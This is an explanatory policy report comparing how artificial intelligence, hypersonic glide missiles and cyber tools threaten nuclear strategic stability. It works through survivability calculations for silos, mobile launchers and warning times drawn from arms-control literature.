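# Which emerging technologies most threaten nuclear stability: artificial intelligence, hypersonic missiles and cyber tools compared

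## What strategic stability is and what keeps nuclear forces survivable

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. It rests on deterrence, which means that a state holds back from attacking because it expects devastating retaliation. That expectation makes sense only if enough of the victim's weapons would survive the attack. Much of the current worry about survival concerns artificial intelligence (AI), hypersonic missiles and cyber tools, and analysts disagree about which of them endangers stability most.

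A common view is that strategic stability depends on survivability, the likelihood that nuclear forces, and the means to order their use, outlast an attack. On this view, a technology's effect depends on how it is used. It makes nuclear war more likely when it helps an attacker find, reach or disable a rival's weapons, and less likely when it helps the owner hide them or keep in contact with them. *Emerging Technologies and Challenges to Nuclear Stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) allows that emerging technologies in combination could let a state track submarines, mobile launchers and bombers continuously, but also that the same technologies could help the owners of those forces deceive the tracker and communicate more reliably.

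Not everyone puts survivability first. In *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, Kroenig (2021) argues that geopolitics must also be considered, and that new technology in the armed forces of the United States and its allies will probably reinforce stability. Surveys of experts have not settled the matter.

### What "stability" means

Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense at the New START arms treaty talks, observed that strategic stability in its narrow sense means the absence of incentives to strike first or build up nuclear forces. More loosely, he noted, it can mean the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear powers, or an international situation that does not tend towards war. American officials usually intend the narrow sense, while Russian officials move between all three. Chinese officials have at times declined to apply the term to China, on the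 ground that stability first requires a rough nuclear balance. Two delegations can therefore agree that a weapon harms strategic stability but object to it for different reasons. The narrow sense is the useful one for comparing technologies because it concerns the advantage of shooting first, which a weapon can change.

Strategic stability can coexist with a good deal of fighting. Leaders who feel sure that no war will turn nuclear may be more willing to start a smaller one, which strategists call the stability–instability paradox. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) describes Ukraine as a possible case, where Russia invaded and Western governments sent advanced weapons while both sides were still afraid to use nuclear weapons.

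The narrow sense has two parts. Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to use nuclear weapons first during a confrontation. The American economist Thomas Schelling, who gave the idea its classic form, focused on the fear that the other side is about to fire. Suppose a state keeps most of its missiles in silos, and its rival has missiles that each carry several warheads and can aim them at separate targets. One such missile can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. If the state's leaders think an attack is coming, they can launch now or wait and perhaps have little left to launch. They may decide to fire even if they don't want a war. Strategists call this pressure "use them or lose them".

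Arms-race stability is the absence of pressure to build more or new weapons in response to a rival. China's new silos illustrate this pressure. The US Department of Defense assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. More silos help protect China's missiles because an attacker has more targets to hit. But the buildup also gives China more missiles that can threaten the United States. American nuclear advocates are pushing for more deployed warheads in response, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), and the United States could call that step a precaution too.

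James Acton, a scholar of nuclear policy, treats crisis stability and arms-race stability as the same concern over different timescales. A state that fears a first strike can fire within minutes or days, raise the alert level of its forces within hours or days, relocate weapons over months, or enlarge its arsenal over years. So a technology can begin to destabilise long before any military deploys it.

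### Five ways to secure a second strike

A second strike is retaliation with the forces that survive a first strike, and for decades strategists have judged weapons by how they affect the ability to carry one out. In the early 1950s the United States kept its bombers and atomic bombs on a few crowded airfields, where a surprise Soviet raid might have destroyed them. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter brought this problem to a wide public in his 1958 article *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. Schelling concluded, counterintuitively, that weapons that can destroy a rival's retaliatory forces are "bad" because they reward striking quickly, while weapons fit only for destroying its society are "good".

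Governments have never been content with that. They also practise counterforce, which means targeting an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities, and build missile defences to intercept missiles or warheads in flight. Their motive, damage limitation, is reasonable, because every warhead destroyed or intercepted is one that does not reach a city. But a rival can hardly tell a force built to limit damage in a war from one built to start a war.

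Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025), in *Deterring or Spiralling?*, a study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, list five ways to secure a second strike:

- **Numbers.** A state builds more weapons than an attacker could destroy in one go.
- **Hardening.** It encases missiles in concrete and steel, so that an attacker's warhead must land very close to do its work.
- **Mobility.** It keeps weapons moving, so that the attacker's information about them goes stale.
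- **Concealment.** It hides them, since an attacker cannot aim at what it cannot locate.
- **Delegated launch authority.** It loosens the conditions for launch or lets commanders below the national leader give the order, so that killing the leader does not prevent retaliation.

Delegation is the odd one out. It protects no weapon, and it puts the power to start a nuclear war into more hands.

Silos rely on hardening and numbers. The United States has 400 silo-based missiles with one warhead each, so an attacker has to use at least one warhead to destroy each missile. Mobile launchers, which are vehicles that carry and fire a ballistic missile, rely on movement and concealment. In a crisis they leave their garrisons and scatter along roads and under cover. Bombers are easy targets on the ground and survive by taking off in time or spreading out over many airfields. They can be recalled after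 takeoff, which President Eisenhower liked. Ballistic missile submarines rely mainly on concealment, helped by the large area of ocean they can move through.

Submarines reassure theorists more than any other nuclear force because a country doesn't have to fire their missiles quickly to save them. Kristensen and Korda estimate that about 970 of the 1,770 deployed U.S. warheads are at sea. But they also point out that modern submarine missiles, fired from close to a rival's coast, can arrive much faster than missiles launched from another continent. Submarines may therefore make the country they patrol near feel less safe, even if they make their owner feel safer.

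In 2025, conventionally armed Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's long-range bombers, leaving about 60 of a fleet of roughly 67. Satellite images showed Russia dispersing many of the aircraft to other bases during the year. Ellison and colleagues conclude from the general record that no second strike is invulnerable, and the Russian losses suggest that one part of it, the bombers, can be attacked cheaply.

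### Command, warning and the pressure to launch early

Missiles that survive an attack can deter only if launch orders can reach them. The nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3) consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures that warn of attack and carry those orders. In a missile attack, infrared satellites would first detect the heat of the rising rockets. Large ground radars would then detect the missiles or warheads. Officers would judge whether the satellite and radar data showed a real attack, and the national leader would decide whether to retaliate. Russia and the United States both require detection by two independent methods before they authorise retaliation.

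China appears to be building something similar. According to Kristensen and Korda, the US Department of Defense estimates that Chinese satellites can detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes.

A system this fast allows a country to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. This addresses the vulnerability of silos because the missiles would be gone before the silos were hit. But the leader must decide within minutes on sensor data alone, and a ballistic missile, unlike one of Eisenhower's bombers, cannot be recalled. Russian and American governments have insisted for decades that they need missiles on high alert to keep this option. China still declares that it will never use nuclear weapons first, and a launch on warning would not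 strictly break that promise if the warning were true.

Trinkunas and Lin expect new technology to push more states this way. A government that thinks its missiles have become vulnerable may adopt launch on warning, or delegate launch authority in case an attack cuts off the leadership. Either step protects the second strike but also makes a mistaken or unauthorised launch easier, so making forces more survivable does not always make them safer.

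### How a technology can destabilise

A technology can actually make nuclear forces vulnerable. If a state learned to locate nearly all of a rival's launchers and submarines, its leaders might conclude in a crisis that a first strike would work. They would need to be very sure, because even a few surviving warheads can destroy several cities. If the rival's leaders knew their forces were vulnerable, they would also have reason to fire early.

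A technology can also destabilise by making a state fear that its forces are vulnerable. Ellison and colleagues describe a government that concludes its adversary is pursuing new weapons to prepare a first strike, and then arms itself or even considers a preventive attack. This can happen almost regardless of whether the new weapons work. Evidence about such fears is bound to be thinner than evidence about physical vulnerability, because physics and arithmetic can show how many missiles an attack would destroy but not what another country's military leaders believe.

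Nuclear war could start even if both sides' forces are survivable. A faulty sensor can raise a false alarm about an attack on forces that are safe. Entanglement, the sharing of bases, satellites or networks by nuclear and conventional forces, can make a conventional strike look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that Kristensen and Korda assess to have nuclear missions. Both governments took care to keep the fighting conventional, so the case shows that such strikes can happen between nuclear-armed states, but not that they lead to nuclear use.

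### The three technologies

Hypersonic missiles can change course while flying at five times the speed of sound or more. Only the manoeuvrability is new, since the warheads of long-range ballistic missiles already reach that speed as they re-enter the atmosphere. A rocket carries a boost-glide vehicle to the edge of space, where it separates and glides to its target without an engine. A hypersonic cruise missile is also launched by a rocket, but an air-breathing engine then powers its flight. Russia says it has equipped two missile regiments with a nuclear-armed glider called Avangard. China has the largest arsenal of glide missiles, most of which have only conventional missions.

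Cyber tools are software and techniques for getting into computers and networks to spy on them, corrupt their data or stop them working. They can also have physical effects. The Stuxnet virus, discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The most likely target in a nuclear arsenal is the command system. Trinkunas and Lin note that an attacker could, in principle, use cyber tools to cut forces off from the people who command them.

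AI is software that does work that would otherwise take human judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in a satellite photograph or summarising large numbers of reports. It is an enabling technology and affects a nuclear arsenal only through something else, for example by helping a satellite search better, a missile steer better or a hacker work faster, or by changing the assessment an officer receives. Anyone ranking AI against a weapon such as a missile therefore has to specify which use of AI they mean.

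Outsiders cannot be sure how much nuclear command systems already use AI, because every nuclear-armed state keeps these systems secret. Kristensen and Korda think AI clearly contributes to many of them now, and say analysts assume it is used mainly for support tasks, such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators, rather than for targeting or launch decisions. Daryl Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into these systems. The two accounts could both be right if the race is still mostly in support tasks, but outsiders cannot check whether it is.

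### Nuclear arsenals at the end of 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026 follow. The stockpile consists of warheads available for use, and deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| State | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile | Total, including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
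| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| **All nine** | **4,012** | **9,745** | **12,187** |

Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads sit on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The world total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The usable stockpile grew by roughly 130 in a year, partly because SIPRI revised its estimate for Russia. The figures for China and India are the least certain because outsiders don't know how many warheads those countries keep on their missiles in peacetime.

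Estimates will probably get worse, because New START, the last treaty that obliged Russia and the United States to exchange data, expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. If it existed, it achieved little. In October the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Садитесь, тройка!* that the two governments had no treaty, informal understanding or negotiation on limits, for the first time since the 1970s. President Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for a time, but the Trump administration did not want to restrict its own arsenal while China's was growing, and it wants China in any new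 agreement.

The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reported low expectations of any major deal, and Hilotin (2026), in *'No winners in nuclear war'*, reported a pledge of dialogue to reduce nuclear risks. Such talks would have more to cover than warhead counts. Nelson (2025), in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?*, argues that emerging technologies are more likely to strengthen defences, or to ease the mutual fear that drives arms races, when arms control addresses the qualities of weapons rather than their quantities. Quantities are not currently limited either. The United States has about 800 warheads for its silo-based missiles and keeps half of them in storage, and no treaty now prevents it from putting those back on the missiles.

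## Calculating how much of an arsenal survives a first strike

To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker must locate each launcher, distinguish it from decoys, track it until a warhead arrives, and destroy it. The attacker can also target the command system, so that orders never reach the remaining weapons, and try to intercept whatever the victim still fires. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, Glaser and Fetter (2016) used much the same list to assess the prospects of an American attack on China.

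Each job has some probability of success, so the outcome is largely a matter of multiplication. Let *n* be the number of launchers of one type, *f* the chance that the attacker locates a given launcher in time, and *k* the chance that it destroys a launcher it has located. On average,

survivors = *n* × (1 − *f* × *k*)

Silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers each need their own sum, because *f* and *k* differ so much between them. Now let *c* be the chance that launch orders get through, and *m* the share of retaliating missiles that the attacker's defences intercept:

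expected retaliation = *c* × (1 − *m*) × survivors

If the missiles carry several warheads each, the answer grows in proportion.

The attacker must succeed at every step, so small failure rates compound. Suppose it has a 90% chance of success at each of locating, identifying, tracking and destroying a launcher. Then *f* is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, *k* is 0.9, and about 34 launchers out of 100 survive. If orders get through with probability 0.9 and defences stop a fifth of the missiles, about 25 arrive.

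The product *f* × *k* can also never exceed the smaller of *f* and *k*. An attacker that cannot find the launchers gains little from better warheads, and better surveillance does little if every warhead misses its silo. A new technology therefore helps an attacker most when it improves whichever step the attacker does worse, finding launchers or destroying them.

### Averages and clean sweeps

If an attacker has a 0.9 probability of destroying each of 100 launchers, ten survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about one in 38,000. At a probability of 0.99, one launcher survives on average, but the chance of destroying all 100 is still only about 37% (0.99 to the power of 100). A 90% chance of destroying them all would require a probability of about 0.999 per launcher.

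These figures assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. In real attacks their fates are linked, which can help either side. Suppose an attacker has probably, but not certainly, worked out how a rival's launchers move in wartime, so that it destroys all of them nine times in ten and none of them one time in ten. The average is still ten survivors, but the chance of losing every launcher rises from one in 38,000 to 90%. The average therefore greatly understates the danger to the owner of a shared weakness, such as a common radio signal or a predictable hiding place. The attacker faces an equal danger from surprises that protect many launchers at once, such as decoys that the owner never used in peacetime.

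Command is the clearest shared weakness, which is why *c* differs from the other terms. Suppose ten of the 100 launchers survive on average and *c* is 0.5, so the expected retaliation is five missiles. If each launcher has its own link to the leadership and the links fail independently, the chance of no retaliation is about 0.6%. If every launcher depends on one link, the chance is at least 50%. The expected retaliation is the same in both cases, so it is not a sufficient measure by itself.

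The intercepted share *m* also varies with the size of the salvo. A defence has a limited number of interceptors, so it stops a larger share of a small salvo than of a large one. A first strike that shrinks the retaliatory salvo therefore raises *m*.

### Silos, where accuracy decides

A silo cannot move, so *f* is close to 1 once the attacker has mapped the field. Glaser and Fetter thought it highly likely that American intelligence had located all of China's older operational silos, since civilian analysts had found several in commercial satellite photographs. The remaining term, *k*, combines several factors. The National Academies' *The Sensitivity of Strike Results to Preattack Planning Factors* lists the weapon's reliability, its chance of getting past defences, and the damage it does on arrival.

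The physicist Art Hobson set out the standard damage calculation in *The ICBM Basing Question* (1991). He assumed that a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within a certain lethal radius and otherwise leaves it intact. Accuracy is measured by the median miss distance, meaning that half of all warheads land within that distance of their target. The chance that a silo survives one working warhead is 0.5 raised to the power (lethal radius ÷ median miss distance)².

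The squaring makes accuracy especially valuable. The political scientist Daryl Press gives modern inputs of a 335-kiloton warhead and a silo that withstands 3,000 pounds per square inch, for which Hobson's equations give a lethal radius of about 220 metres. In 1985 the American Minuteman III missile had a median miss distance of 183 metres, and the silo would survive one working warhead 37% of the time. At today's distance of about 120 metres, it would survive 10% of the time. If one warhead in ten is a dud, two warheads together had an 81% chance of destroying the silo in 1985 and have a 96% chance now. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, published almost the same estimates, 79% and 96%.

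Submarine missiles improved more. A single submarine-launched warhead had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017, according to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a brief by Press and Keir Lieber published that year by *International Security*.

With two warheads per silo and a *k* of 96%, an attack on 100 silos leaves four missiles on average and has less than a 2% chance of destroying them all. Planners used to stop at two warheads per silo because the first explosions could wreck the warheads that followed, a problem they call fratricide. Press argues that greater accuracy has largely removed that limit. On the same assumptions, a third warhead raises *k* to about 99.3% and the chance of destroying all 100 missiles to about one half. That attack would use 300 warheads, and the calculation assumes that the owner has not already launched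 on warning.

The number of warheads in each silo matters too. Hobson's "price to attack" is the number of warheads an attacker uses for each one it destroys. For a two-warhead attack on ordinary silos, this ratio was about 2 when each silo's missile carried one warhead and about 0.2 when it carried ten. A ratio below 1 means the attacker destroys more warheads than it uses.

### Mobile launchers and the barrage problem

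Mobile launchers are easily damaged, so almost any nuclear warhead that lands near one will destroy it. But the crew can drive away while the missile is in flight, which Fetter and Sankaran say takes 20 to 40 minutes for long-range ballistic missiles. American nuclear missiles cannot receive new target data after launch. An attacker who knows only where the launcher was must therefore hit everywhere it could have gone, which strategists call a barrage.

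A launcher moving at 60 km/h for 30 minutes may be anywhere within 30 km of its starting point, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys any launcher within 5 km, it covers about 79 square kilometres, and dividing the first area by the second gives 36 warheads for a single launcher. If the launcher has only 15 minutes, the radius is 15 km and the number falls to 9, because the area grows with the square of the time.

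Circles can't cover an area without leaving gaps or overlapping, so 36 is only approximate. In the pattern Hobson uses, where the circles touch without overlapping, 33 warheads would cover 91% of the area. Covering all of it would take about 44.

Published estimates fall in the same range. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an attacker would need at least several dozen warheads for each launcher that can use many roads or drive off them, and several to a dozen for each launcher confined to one road. A launcher that can travel 30 km in either direction along one road could be anywhere on a 60 km stretch. If each warhead covers 10 km of road, the attacker needs six, which is consistent with their estimate.

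The answer is sensitive to three things.

The lethal radius depends on the vehicle. For a 500-kiloton warhead, Hobson estimated a radius of 7.1 km against the Soviet SS-25 launcher, essentially a large truck, and 1.6 km against an armoured launcher that the United States was then developing. Covering the same 30 km circle would therefore take about 18 warheads against the truck and about 350 against the armoured vehicle.

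The attacker must count the launcher's driving time from the last sighting, not from the missile's launch. If a satellite last saw the launcher an hour before the attacker fired, the launcher has had 90 minutes to move by the time the missile arrives, and the barrage rises to 324 warheads. Hobson allows about five minutes for the alarm, starting up and bracing the vehicle against blast, which cuts 30 minutes of driving to 25 and the barrage from 36 warheads to 25.

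Launchers that leave the same garrison together can be hit by the same barrage. Hobson considered a force of 500 SS-25s parked nine to a garrison. If they had driven for less than ten minutes, a single American submarine could destroy nearly all of them. After 40 minutes, the attacker would need about 1,000 warheads. If 100 launchers were already far apart, destroying them would take 36 warheads each, or 3,600 in total, about twice as many as the United States has deployed. Hobson also expected around 15% of launchers to survive even a full barrage, because some warheads fail and the pattern has gaps.

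Owners can lose this advantage if their launchers communicate often by radio. Green and Long, replying to Glaser and Fetter, pointed out that the signals can reveal a launcher's rough position, and that this is enough for a barrage.

The 2025 war between Israel and Iran gives a rough measurement of *f* × *k* against a real mobile force, though a conventional one. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports Israel's claim to have destroyed 120 Iranian missile launchers, a third of the force. That puts *f* × *k* at about 0.33, far below 0.99, even though Israel had a whole campaign rather than a single strike, had spent years gathering intelligence and had smuggled attack drones into Iran. But Iran's salvos shrank by more than a third, from 150 missiles in the first two waves to tens in later ones, so a hunted force may lose more of its firepower than the launcher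 count implies.

### Which variable each technology moves

Most of the technologies in dispute appear on both sides of the calculation.

| Technology | How it can help the attacker | How it can help the owner |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate warheads | Raises *k*, above all against silos | Little direct help |
| Satellites in large constellations | Raises *f* by shortening the time since the last sighting | Raises *c* by giving orders more routes |
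| AI | Raises *f* by sorting sensor data faster | Lowers *f* by generating decoy radio traffic |
| Cyber tools | Lowers *c*, and raises *f* through spying | Little direct help |
| Boost-glide vehicles | Could raise *k* against moving targets | Lowers *m* by flying beneath some interceptors |
| Missile defence | Raises *m* | Lowers *k* if it protects silos or bases |

The entry on boost-glide vehicles needs a qualification, because a glider that received a launcher's new position in flight could replace a 36-warhead barrage with one or two shots. But Fetter and Sankaran say the United States has kept the data links this requires off its nuclear missiles because an enemy might interfere with them or even divert the warhead. One expert told Press that he wished America's enemies would let their nuclear weapons accept updates, because "we'd be in there in a minute".

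### How many survivors are enough

The formula estimates how many weapons survive, but strategists disagree about how many are enough. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is making arsenals harder to hide and protect. In their view, better accuracy has made hardening less effective, better sensors have made concealment less effective, and cuts since the Cold War have reduced the protection that came from numbers. They accept that powerful states can still protect their arsenals, but expect weaker states with few weapons to struggle. They conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid cutting its own forces.

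Their critics doubt that the trend runs this way. In *The End of MAD?*, which introduces a set of studies on mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defence, Glaser (2025) concludes that American prospects for limiting damage are "poor and declining". An essay in War on the Rocks calls on the United States to stop targeting nuclear forces because enough Chinese and Russian weapons would survive to make the effort pointless.

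Others say that a country needs very few surviving weapons to deter an attack. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that any real political leader would consider a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb down on one city a catastrophic blunder, and that ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history". On this view, retaliation does not have to be likely, as long as the attacker cannot rule it out. Press calls people who think this way optimists. Pessimists reply that deterrence also has to work on an enraged or desperate enemy in the middle of a war, and that only assured retaliation will do that.

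Press's best evidence is that nearly every nuclear-armed state has sought assured retaliation, regardless of what its scholars advised. China was long the exception. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) modelled Soviet and American first strikes on China's arsenal at three dates between 1984 and 2010 and found its ability to retaliate "far from assured" throughout. Nobody attacked China, and Wu infers that Beijing's standard for effective deterrence was very low. But Wu's earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, notes that the Soviet Union made nuclear threats against China in 1969, when China already had the bomb. A small chance of retaliation evidently didn't prevent those threats. China has since moved towards a larger and more secure force, which suggests that its leaders no longer find the old standard adequate.

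Much of the disagreement comes from treating deterrence and damage limitation as one question, as Glaser and Fetter show. Robert McNamara, US defense secretary in the 1960s, defined "assured destruction" as the ability to kill 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. His analysts thought this would take about 200 one-megaton warheads. They arrived at that figure mostly because additional warheads would add little damage, rather than by studying what Soviet leaders feared. Later estimates that included fire found that killing a fifth of the population would take about 70 warheads for the Soviet Union and 40 for the United States. Glaser and Fetter therefore place the threshold for meaningful damage limitation between ten medium-sized warheads on ten American cities and 40 megatons.

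A country can deter an attack with far less retaliatory damage than its full arsenal could inflict. A US defense secretary once told President Johnson that if a first strike and missile defences could cut American deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million, the Soviet Union would "lose their deterrent". Glaser and Fetter think this was probably wrong, because it is hard to name anything a president would do if it meant losing 10 million lives but not if it meant losing 120 million. Still, if war came anyway, the smaller toll would be far better.

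Survivability beyond Bundy's minimum matters under that last condition. In calm times a leader compares attacking with leaving things alone, and ten surviving enemy warheads make attacking absurd. A leader convinced that the enemy is about to launch compares striking now, and being hit by perhaps ten warheads, with waiting and perhaps being hit by a hundred. Ten survivors may not deter that leader. So the optimists are probably right about an attack out of the blue, but that doesn't settle what happens in a crisis.

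CSIS calculates that in the 2030s, if China's forces were on high alert, at most 22 of its mobile launchers would survive an American first strike, with fewer than 30 working warheads. Thirty warheads would devastate American cities, but advocates of larger missile defences hope to stop a salvo of that size. In peacetime, with the launchers in their garrisons, far fewer would survive. China would therefore have to disperse its launchers early in a crisis, and Glaser and Fetter warn that the United States might detect the preparations and feel pressure to attack before they were complete.

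## Hypersonic missiles, warning time and missile defence

Hypersonic missiles worry many officials because they seem to leave leaders with less time and less reliable information when deciding whether to disperse launchers, or to fire silo-based missiles before an attack lands. General John Hyten, while vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, raised the possibility that they could be used in a surprise nuclear first strike. General Gregory Guillot, who heads the command that defends North America, has called them "probably the most technologically challenging threat we're facing, as well as the most destabilizing", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Extra $475 Million Puts Hypersonic Interceptor Program Back on Track*.

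### How a glider flies

Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated a glider with the characteristics of the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle that flew in 2010 and 2011. After its rocket burns out, the glider coasts above the atmosphere like an ordinary warhead, then re-enters the upper atmosphere and pulls out of its descent. In the simulation, it begins to glide ten minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch site, at an altitude of 49 km and a speed of 6.1 km per second. Near the target, it rolls upside down so that its lift pulls it into a dive.

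At 6 km per second, the glider's motion around the curved Earth offsets nearly three-fifths of its weight, and lift must carry the rest. The modelled glider has a lift-to-drag ratio of 2.6, so every 2.6 units of lift come with one unit of drag. At first it loses about 1.6 metres per second of speed every second. By the time it has slowed to 3 km per second, after 6,000 km, lift must carry about 85% of the weight and the glider loses speed twice as fast. It sinks as it slows, because it needs denser air to produce enough lift. To turn, it rolls to one side and points some of its lift sideways, which leaves less to hold it up, so every turn reduces its speed and range.

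A ballistic warhead, by contrast, coasts through space on a path that radar operators can predict. Some ballistic missiles carry a manoeuvring warhead, with flaps or fins that can shift its point of impact by hundreds of kilometres, but only in the last minute or so, after it re-enters the atmosphere. The United States deployed one on its Pershing II missile in the 1980s. Wright and Tracy, in *Hypersonic Weapons*, point out that a manoeuvring warhead is close to being a glider that re-enters late. The HTV-2 glider was meant to cover about 60% of a 7,600 km test flight below an altitude of 50 km, while a manoeuvring warhead on a long-range missile would cover well under 10% of its path below that altitude.

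Hypersonic cruise missiles use scramjets, air-breathing engines that burn fuel in air flowing through them faster than sound. Military scramjets burn hydrocarbon fuel, which limits them to about eight to ten times the speed of sound (Mach 8 to 10). Wright and Tracy (2024), in *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles*, modelled the American X-51A and found that such missiles can weigh less than gliders, which would allow an aircraft to carry more of them. But they can fly only a couple of thousand kilometres.

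### Which weapons are gliders

Mukhina (2026), in *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times*, describes the Oreshnik as a ballistic missile. Press reports often call it hypersonic, and its warheads do reach hypersonic speed. Of the weapons below, only Avangard, the DF-17 and the American design are gliders.

| Weapon | Country | How it flies | Reported performance or use |
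|---|---|---|---|
| Avangard | Russia | Boost-glide vehicle | Mach 20 or more, intercontinental range; on duty since December 2019 |
| DF-17 | China | Boost-glide vehicle | Mach 5–10, 1,200 km; China declared it operational in October 2019 |
| Common Hypersonic Glide Body | United States | Boost-glide vehicle | Initial speed of Mach 10–12, more than 2,775 km; conventional warhead |
| Tsirkon | Russia | Hypersonic cruise missile | Mach 6–8, 400–1,000 km |
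| Kinzhal | Russia | Ballistic missile that an aircraft launches; manoeuvres with fins | Mach 10, up to about 1,500 km |
| Oreshnik | Russia | Ballistic missile with six warheads | Three firings at Ukraine by September 2026 |

When Wright and Tracy surveyed the American programmes in 2023, the Army and Navy were both building missiles around the common glider. The Air Force had tested a separate glide missile but announced that year, after several failures, that it did not plan to buy it.

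Combat in Ukraine is weak evidence about gliders, since Oreshnik isn't one. Its accuracy is also in doubt. Struck-Feshchenko (2026) reported in *Oreshnik Misses* that a leaked Russian factory letter suggests a guidance fault dating from Soviet times may cause misses of tens of kilometres. If so, the missile is useless against silos, because even a 335-kiloton warhead must land within a few hundred metres of a silo to destroy it. Missiles can also get through defences without gliding. In one night in August 2026, Ukraine shot down 98 of 115 drones but none of 24 ballistic missiles, according to preliminary figures in *Ukraine strikes Russian oil refineries in 'long range' attacks* (The Irish Times, 2026). A shortage of interceptors may explain much of this, as President Zelenskiy said that allied deliveries of air defence missiles had fallen to a third of their 2025 level.

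### Do gliders arrive sooner?

Hypersonic gliders arrive only a few minutes sooner than ballistic warheads on their usual path. Fetter and Sankaran cite figures from Tracy and Wright, who compared the two weapons launched on the same type of rocket. At a range of 6,000 km, the glider takes 19 minutes and the ballistic warhead 25. At 8,500 km, the times are 28 and 31 minutes. The ballistic warhead takes longer because its most fuel-efficient path climbs more than 1,000 km above the Earth.

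A ballistic missile can also fly a lower, flatter path, called a depressed trajectory. This route is shorter and avoids the long drag of a glide, so the missile arrives 2 to 4 minutes before the glider. Nuclear-armed states have had to plan for such attacks for decades. Hyten told senators in 2019 that a hypersonic weapon might arrive in half the 30 minutes a ballistic missile takes, or less, "depending on where it is launched from". That qualification is important because any missile arrives sooner if it is launched from closer.

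Defenders of the Pentagon's view have questioned Tracy and Wright's model. Breaking Defense (2021) asked whether the HTV-2, which last flew in 2011, represents newer weapons well, and noted that Tracy and Wright accept that a better design would change their results significantly. But the common American glider has an estimated lift-to-drag ratio of 2.2, below the HTV-2's 2.6, so the model probably overstates its performance. The objection is stronger for Avangard, because Russia has not published comparable data.

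### Warning and the two-sensor rule

Ellison and colleagues write that gliders evade or reduce the initial detection that warning satellites provide. Tracy and Wright's calculations contradict this. The rocket that launches a glider is as bright as any other large missile. They estimate that at 5.4 km per second, the glider's upper surface reaches 1,310 to 1,950 kelvin, while a ballistic warhead in space stays below about 300 kelvin. Based on what American satellites can detect, they calculate that the older ones, which spotted Iraqi Scud launches in the 1991 Gulf War, could follow a typical intercontinental glider for the first 19 minutes of its glide. Newer ones could probably follow it almost to the end.

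The Earth's curve limits how far ground radar can see. A radar can see a warhead 1,000 km up from about 3,400 km away, but a glider at 50 km from only about 800 km. This matters for launch on warning because American doctrine requires two independent detections, one from satellites and one from radars, a rule known as dual phenomenology. Because the two rely on different physical effects, a single fault is unlikely to affect both.

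Fetter and Sankaran analyse a hypersonic glider attack from the Russian missile base at Dombarovsky on the silos around Minot, North Dakota. The path crosses almost directly over the American warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so this is the best case for radar. The radar still detects the glider 9 minutes later than it would detect a ballistic warhead, and the glider lands 3 minutes earlier than the warhead would. The president must give the launch order at least 9 minutes before impact for all the missiles in the silos to escape.

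| | Ballistic warhead | Glider |
|---|---|---|
| Time from radar detection to impact | 23 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Time needed to launch all the missiles | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Time left for a decision | 14 minutes | 2 minutes |

Two minutes is not enough for a considered decision, and on other routes radar would detect the glider even later. Shorter warning is the best-supported concern about hypersonic missiles, but it doesn't show that a glider attack could succeed. Russia would need hundreds of intercontinental gliders to threaten the 400 American silos, and it has equipped two regiments with them. Other weapons could also avoid the radars. Russia's Sarmat missile could carry ordinary warheads over the southern hemisphere, out of view of north-facing radars. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense* describes a 2021 Chinese test in which a weapon on a partly orbital path released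 a glider. A weapon on such a path could also approach from an unexpected direction.

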